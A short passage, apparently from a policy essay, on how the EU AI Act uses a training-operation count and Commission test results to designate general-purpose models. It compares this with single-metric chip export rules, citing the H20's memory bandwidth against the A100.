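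Under the AI Act, the operation count determines which providers must notify the Commission, and the Commission can use test results to designate a model or remove its designation. A higher threshold would do less harm in Europe than in a system with no way to designate smaller models, provided the Commission looks for them. A single measure has worked badly for chips. The H20 had half the A100's processing-performance score but read its memory twice as fast.
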